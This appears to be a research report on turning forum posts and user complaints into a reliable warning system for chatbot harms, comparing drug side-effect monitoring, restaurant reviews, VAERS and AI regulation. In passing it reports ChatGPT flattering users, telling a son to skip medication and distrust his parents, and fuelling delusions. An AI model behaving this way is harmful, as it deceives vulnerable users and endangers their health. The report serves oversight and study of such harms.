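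OpenAI says on its Alignment Blog that AI models now review millions of conversations for ways ChatGPT has failed the user. The models detect problems that users state openly, problems suggested by a slight change of tone, and some that users do not seem to notice. OpenAI expects this to help it find gaps in its rules. If the review works as described, it covers far more than any forum could.

But these records help only if the company examines them. OpenAI had the same kinds of records in March 2025, yet its leaders noticed the new behaviour only because of emails from strangers. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, which suggests the company could have detected the problem while it was happening.

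Detection is also of little use if nobody can respond in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found failures in one of the protections OpenAI introduced after the events of 2025. Adding forum posts to an overloaded team's work might only lengthen the delays.

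Reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. A company that searched every conversation for harm could therefore cause some of the privacy complaints that are common on r/ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to encrypt messages so that its own staff cannot read them. Software would look for safety problems, and a small team would see only the most serious cases. Users who publish their conversations might then give engineers evidence they could not otherwise see.

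Chat logs also leave out what happens after the user closes the app. A log may show someone planning to cancel therapy, but not whether they did so or how their partner coped. Relatives who post on Reddit sometimes know these things. Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's records, so public posts are among the few sources a journalist or regulator can use to check whether the company's account is complete.

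### Can users report a chatbot to the authorities?

Privacy law offers the strongest official route, at least in Europe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone can complain to a data protection authority about how a company has handled their data, and companies generally have to report a leak to the authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Eleven days after Reddit users posted their screenshots of the chat-title bug, Italy's authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and cited the leak among its reasons. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, until OpenAI had added clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

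Laws written specifically for AI place most reporting duties on companies. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a suicide or a large data leak could count. Ordinary users have no duty to report and no special form for incidents, but anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority.

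The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, comes closest to giving forums an official role. It asks companies to look for serious incidents in outside sources, including social media posts and incident databases, and to make it easier for users to report them. But the code doesn't specify how thorough the search should be, so a company could satisfy that part by reading a few prominent threads.

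California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, but only about "critical safety incidents." These are events such as a stolen model that leads to injury, a loss of control that causes a death, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law would not cover a user's report of seeing a stranger's conversations or of a friend becoming delusional.

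New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers similarly extreme events, so its reports will not help anyone learn about everyday chatbot harms. It gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

That leaves most Americans with consumer protection. Anyone can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares complaints with other law enforcement agencies and uses them to look for patterns, but does not resolve individual cases. State officials have similar powers. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (June 2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of users' safety.

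Few people seem to have complained to the FTC about ChatGPT in its first years. WIRED requested every complaint that mentioned ChatGPT and received 200, dated from January 2023 to August 2025. Many were about ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, and only a handful alleged delusions or similar crises. One came from a mother in Utah, who reported that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She contacted the FTC on 13 March 2025, six weeks before OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. That September, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, but the inquiry was mainly about children and teenagers, and it is not known whether her complaint contributed to it.

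## Can scattered reports be turned into a dependable warning?

The Utah mother's complaint to the FTC described one family. Someone would have had to combine her report with many more to learn whether ChatGPT was giving other people the same advice. Medicine regulators and city health departments have tried combining public posts this way. It worked for food poisoning, because officials could phone the people who had posted and inspect the restaurants, but it worked badly for drug side effects when software only counted posts on Facebook and Twitter. No public system appears to have led from a post about a chatbot to a verified fault and a repair.

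### Drug side effects on Facebook and Twitter

WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017, tested whether social media could reveal drug side effects earlier than official reports. Its main study, *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018), collected millions of Facebook and Twitter posts from March 2012 to March 2015 that mentioned any of 75 drugs. Software picked out possible side effects, and the researchers applied the same statistical methods to the posts and to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects.

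The researchers could check the results against two lists of known answers, each with dates, one of 200 validated safety signals and one of 62 changes to US drug labels. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a real side effect above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | Facebook and Twitter | VigiBase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking score, 200 signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
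| Ranking score, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Signals found before their listed date, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found before their listed date, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The posts did no better than guessing. The 31 early detections are unimpressive because guessing will also sometimes flag a real side effect early.

Part of the problem was that the software did not recognise patients' wording. According to WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report*, it found twice as many side effects once it could also match wording from old VigiBase reports. Language models have since made it easier to process what patients write. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* describes an analysis of 391,461 Reddit discussions of weight-loss drugs, in which a language model picked up known side effects and possible new ones, such as menstrual changes. But nobody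 had verified the events, and a language model cannot supply a dose or diagnosis that a post leaves out.

The search was also very broad. WEB-RADR concluded that social media might still help with a few subjects, such as skin discomfort and elevated mood, which patients notice and describe readily.

### Patient forums and medical journals

Specialised patient forums have given better results. Nikfarjam, Ransohoff and colleagues (2019), in *Early Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions in Social Health Networks*, searched 7.3 million posts from the patient forum Inspire for eight skin reactions to cancer drugs. They measured each link between a drug and a reaction with the proportional reporting ratio:

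ratio = share of people reporting side effects of this drug who mention the reaction ÷ the same share for other drugs

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 people who report side effects of one drug mention a rash, compared with 100 of 10,000 for other drugs. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is 4. It can be calculated from the reports alone, without knowing how many people took the drug. One could compare chatbots in the same way, using the share of complaints that mention a stranger's data. But if a chatbot had an outage that produced thousands of other complaints, its ratio would fall, which could hide a leak.

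Inspire users described four reactions before the first case reports appeared in medical journals:

- an acne-like rash from the drug erlotinib, 5 months earlier
- nail changes from erlotinib, 3 months earlier
- psoriasis from two newer immune therapies, 9 months earlier
- blistering from the same therapies, 9 months earlier

The average lead is 6.5 months, which the researchers round to seven. This measure is generous because they counted from when users began describing a reaction, not from when there were enough posts to justify an investigation. They also knew which reactions to look for, and they compared the posts with medical journals, which are slow to publish. A lead over official side-effect reports would have been harder to achieve.

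The researchers' most useful finding began with a clinic patient on erlotinib who sweated unusually little. They searched Inspire and found 23 users with the same complaint, the earliest from 2006, though fifteen years of medical literature had not mentioned it. The evidence had been public for about a decade, but no one knew what to search for until a doctor noticed the symptom.

Reviews of this research reach more favourable conclusions than WEB-RADR did. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals* found that nine of 14 studies reported early detection, by three months to nine years. Eight of the nine used specialised health forums or networks. Some of these results count as early detection only in hindsight. One was a single post about heart-valve disease in a woman taking benfluorex, seven months before the drug was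 withdrawn.

*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 studies, most of which recommended using social media to supplement official reports. The review did not assess the studies' quality, and only three of the 60 used Reddit.

Posts also describe milder problems than official reports do. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared posts on the site AskaPatient with official US reports about the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. Only 2.5% of muscle pain reports on AskaPatient were serious, compared with 38.2% of the official ones. The people posting were ten years younger on average.

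### Why restaurant reviews worked

While investigating an outbreak, New York City's health department noticed that customers had reported illnesses on the review site Yelp but not to the department. It then ran a trial with Yelp and Columbia University, described in *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014). Over nine months, software screened about 294,000 reviews and passed 893 to an epidemiologist. Of these, 499 (56%) described something consistent with food poisoning, and 468 of those were recent or gave no date.

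The department had received direct reports of only 3% of the illnesses in those 468 reviews. Staff decided that 129 reviews needed further investigation and managed to interview 27 of the writers by phone. The interviews revealed three outbreaks that the department had not known about, involving 16 illnesses, and inspectors found food-handling violations at all three restaurants.

A review names the restaurant, the illness usually follows within days of the meal, and an inspector can visit the kitchen, so the trial did not depend on complex statistics. Even with these advantages, the staff reached only about a fifth of the people they wanted to question.

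Chicago's health department instead asked people who tweeted about possible food poisoning to file a complaint. Harris, Mansour and colleagues (2014), in *Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness*, report that staff replied to 270 of these tweets over ten months with a link to a complaint form. The form brought in 193 complaints, not all of them from people on Twitter, and the city inspected 133 restaurants, 21 of which failed.

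A site built for such reports can show an outbreak quickly. On 21 August 2015, three reports on Iwaspoisoned.com described seven people who fell ill after eating at one Chipotle restaurant in California. Six more reports arrived the next day and 37 the day after. *A Platform for Crowdsourced Foodborne Illness Surveillance* notes that these reports came before the health department's press release. The department may have known about the outbreak before announcing it, so the site's lead is uncertain.

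### What carries over to chatbots?

Like drugs, chatbots have a great many users, most of whom come to no harm, and when someone is harmed, the cause is often unclear. On Inspire, people who took the diabetes drug metformin often mentioned acne. The drug does not cause acne, but doctors also prescribe it for a hormonal condition that does. Similarly, lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, so chatbots and loneliness would appear together in posts even if chatbots caused none of the loneliness.

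WEB-RADR could test its method because drug safety has a standard dictionary of medical events and long lists of known side effects. Chatbot researchers each draw up their own categories, and there is no official set of confirmed chatbot harms with dates. WEB-RADR discovered that its method was failing only because it had 262 known answers to compare it with, so without a similar set, a chatbot monitor could do equally badly and no one would notice.

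A first reference set could include the chat-title bug of March 2023, the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the three Claude faults of August and September 2025. It would also need updates that caused no trouble, to show how often a method raises false alarms. These few famous cases are not enough, but developers have private records of many more faults and could publish the dates.

Another difference is that a drug's ingredients rarely change, while a developer may update a chatbot several times a year. Reports from before and after an update may therefore describe different products, and few users know which version they used.

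### Reports about one named system

Dai, Raji, Recht and Chen propose collecting reports for this purpose instead of relying on whatever people post. Dai, Raji and colleagues call their approach aggregated individual reporting and define it by three features:

1. People affected by one named system report specific experiences with it.
2. An organiser combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
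3. Certain results lead to action by the organiser.

For example, OpenAI could collect transcripts and comments from ChatGPT users and restore an earlier version if the reports showed widespread dangerous flattery. AIID and AIM do not fit the definition, since they cover every AI system and mostly record separate news events. A subreddit such as r/ChatGPT concerns one system, but nobody has committed to act on its posts.

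Two US reporting systems show why the last two features matter. Patients, health professionals and manufacturers send reports of possible vaccine side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration run. Analysts look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. One case may be a coincidence, but an excess of cases leads to further research and, if necessary, a public warning.

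The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles complaints one by one, passing each to the bank or other company concerned, which has to respond. A thousand customers could each receive a reply without anyone asking why they had all complained. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing the complaints together. The complaints may have more influence than this suggests, because the bureau has said they help it decide which companies to examine. Academic researchers have found worrying patterns in the same data, so the complaints themselves don't explain the lack of known action.

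OpenAI's support desk handled Allan Brooks's report of psychological harm in a similar way. He received replies, but there is no sign that anyone compared his experience with other people's.

A developer that runs the warning system can check its own records and withdraw an update, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside organisation can publish what it finds, but it has less information and often no lasting funding. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's own recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share, especially for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had changed its recommendations.

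The closest thing to a trial with generative AI comes from a hospital system, where clinicians submitted comments about an AI note-taking tool. Researchers grouped the comments and identified types of error that could affect patient safety.

Few people may use a new reporting form if they already have other ways to complain. WEB-RADR also built a phone app for reporting side effects. People in Britain, the Netherlands and Croatia downloaded it more than 10,000 times but sent few reports through it compared with existing routes. Those reports were similar in clinical quality to others and contributed to validated signals. In Burkina Faso and Zambia, reporting rose markedly after the app's launch. The situation of chatbot users is arguably closer to that in Burkina Faso and Zambia, since they have no well-known place to report harm.

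### Does a chatbot harm one group more than others?

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a test for finding such groups while reports are still arriving. For each group, it compares the group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. The starting hypothesis is:

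group's share of reports ≤ β × group's share of users

If the organiser sets β to 1.5 and a group makes up 10% of users, the test raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that the group files more than 15% of reports. One version of the test gathers evidence by betting, as the program that monitored r/ChatGPT did.

As with that program, watching more groups raises the evidence needed for each one. With 29 groups, the evidence must reach 290 to 1. In trials on shuffled vaccine reports, this correction delayed the alarm only slightly.

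An alarm shows that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To conclude that it suffers more harm, one also has to assume something about who reports:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The number b is an upper limit on the group's ratio of reports to harms divided by the average ratio. If the test raises an alarm at β = 1.75 and b is at most 1.25, the group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 / 1.25). The reports alone are not enough to determine b.

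The researchers first ran the test on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β to 2. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published studies later confirmed that young men were most at risk. The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, though, and could use government figures to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

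They then used data on 183,000 mortgage applicants whom three large US lenders had rejected in 2019. They counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. No applicant had filed a report, so the researchers simulated reports under different assumptions about who would complain. With 115 groups and β at 1.6, the betting test needed between 1,688 and 4,157 reports on average. The first group it flagged had a true rate of harm 1.7 to 1.8 times the average.

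A faster but less strict version did much worse when people with the heaviest debts were the most likely to complain. It raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the first groups it flagged were harmed at only 1.05 times the average rate.

Detecting subtle differences may take more reports than a forum can supply. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report, the betting test needed 638 reports with β at 1.2 and 16,425 with β at 1.8. Dai, Garcia and colleagues found only 2,253 r/ChatGPT posts about therapy in three years. Forum users also rarely give their age, sex or race, so the test would usually need a form that asks for them.

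### Forty reports, two explanations

What reports reveal about a fault depends heavily on who files them, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot for a crisis helpline, 10,000 of them in Spanish, and some receive a number that no longer works. The developer gets 200 accurate reports. Spanish speakers make up 10% of those who asked, so their expected share is 20 reports, but they file 40. Either explanation in the table fits these reports exactly.

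| | Spanish speakers | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who asked | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Reports | 40 | 160 |
| **Explanation A: the chatbot fails them more often** | | |
| People given a dead number | 400 (4%) | 1,600 (1.8%) |
| Share of them who report it | 10% | 10% |
| **Explanation B: they report more often** | | |
| People given a dead number | 200 (2%) | 1,800 (2%) |
| Share of them who report it | 20% | 8.9% |

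Under explanation B, a Spanish-language radio station might have told listeners about the reporting form, leading Spanish speakers to report twice as large a share of the harms they experience as the average user does. If the developer allows for this by setting b to 2, the formula correctly gives a relative risk of at least 2 ÷ 2 = 1, which is no evidence of extra harm.

To distinguish between the two explanations, the developer needs a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone complained about them. Verifying the 40 reports would not help, because they are all true under both explanations. In a sample of 1,000 Spanish conversations and 1,000 in other languages, the developer should find about 40 dead numbers in the Spanish group and 18 in the other if explanation A is right, but about 20 in each group if B is right. An outsider could run a similar check by asking the chatbot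 for a helpline many times in each language.

Unequal reporting can also hide a harm. If Spanish speakers received dead numbers at twice the average rate but were half as likely as the average user to report them, they would file exactly their expected share of reports.

### From a post to a verified record

Forums and incident databases could do different parts of the same job. A combined system might work as follows:

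1. Software screens posts about one chatbot, and a person reads those that seem to describe a real event.
2. Someone replies with a link to a form, where the writer can choose to share the transcript, the date and the version.
3. A tester tries to reproduce the fault, or the developer looks for it in its records.
4. The developer repairs a confirmed fault by an agreed deadline, after which the organiser tells a regulator or the public.
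5. An incident database keeps the evidence, the result of the check and the repair.

Most of these steps have precedents, but mainly outside AI.

| Step | Tried elsewhere | Tried for chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen posts | Yelp reviews in New York | By researchers, on r/ChatGPT and X |
| Ask the writer for details | Phone interviews in New York, replies on Twitter in Chicago | In individual cases |
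| Check the fault | Restaurant inspections | By developers and testers, but no known routine for forum posts |
| Tie an action to the result | Vaccine monitoring through VAERS | No known public system |
| Keep a public record | VAERS | AIID, which does not investigate |

The r/ChatGPT user's report that their custom GPT kept revealing its instructions would have been an easy first case. AIID already accepts first-hand posts that someone can corroborate, so it could probably accept a verified report of a specific harm without changing its rules. If a fault exposes private data, the database should withhold details that would help others exploit it until the fault is fixed.

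Dependence and delusions fit step 3 less well, because a tester cannot reproduce them. Investigators could instead compare transcripts from several people who agree to share them, and look for the same behaviour by the chatbot. This would be weaker evidence of cause than a reproduced leak, but much better than a friend's summary.

The combined system would gradually build the reference set that chatbots lack. It should therefore also record checks that found nothing, so that researchers can measure the screening's precision.

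### Did the people who posted agree to this?

Anyone can read a post on r/ChatGPT, but its writer was usually talking to other users, not to a company's safety team or a regulator. WEB-RADR dealt with this by removing identifying details and combining posts before analysts saw them. Without those details, nobody can phone the people who wrote the posts, which is what New York did.

Chicago's approach is a reasonable compromise. Analysts can screen posts without storing usernames, then reply publicly to the few that matter and let each writer decide whether to say more. Anyone can paste an exact quotation into a search engine and find its author, so it is safer to paraphrase published examples, as the r/ChatGPT researchers did.

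Consent is harder when a post describes someone else. A person who writes about a partner's eating disorder can agree to share their own words but not the partner's chats. EU law gives health data extra protection. It makes an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but the partner has not done so. Many of the most serious accounts of delusions come from friends and relatives. These accounts may be the hardest to verify, because someone who trusts the chatbot more than their family may refuse to hand over the transcript.

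Contacting people about their posts can itself do harm. A message from a chatbot's developer might convince a delusional person that the chatbot really had chosen them. People with mental health training should handle such cases, and the organiser needs a plan for posts that suggest someone is in immediate danger. Some users may also stop posting about sensitive subjects once they know a company is watching.

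### What if people try to trigger an alarm?

Once posts can lead to a repair or an investigation, some people will write them to trigger one. A competitor might want a chatbot withdrawn, or users attached to an old version might exaggerate the dangers of the new one. Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews.

A small number of fake reports may be enough to trigger a false warning. In the helpline example, if Spanish speakers had instead filed exactly their expected 20 of the 200 reports, one person could submit 25 fake reports in Spanish and raise the Spanish share to 45 of 225, or 20%. That is again twice the expected share. The sequential test offers little protection because its guarantee assumes that reports are independent, and these would all come from one person with 25 accounts. AI makes it easy to word all 25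 differently.

Requiring a link to the original conversation would stop many fakes, since the developer could check the link against its records. But it would also exclude people who have deleted the conversation or don't want to share it. The organiser could accept their reports and give them less weight until someone has reproduced the fault. Paying for confirmed reports might attract more people to look for faults, but it would also give some of them a reason to invent evidence.

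The developer may also have an interest in the outcome. If only its staff can check the records, they can dismiss a true report as easily as a false one. An outside tester should therefore be able to repeat the check whenever the fault can be reproduced.

Requiring stronger evidence for more drastic responses can also limit the damage from fake reports. A sudden rise in reports is enough reason to test the chatbot, but withdrawing a version that millions of people use should normally require a reproduced fault or several verified transcripts.
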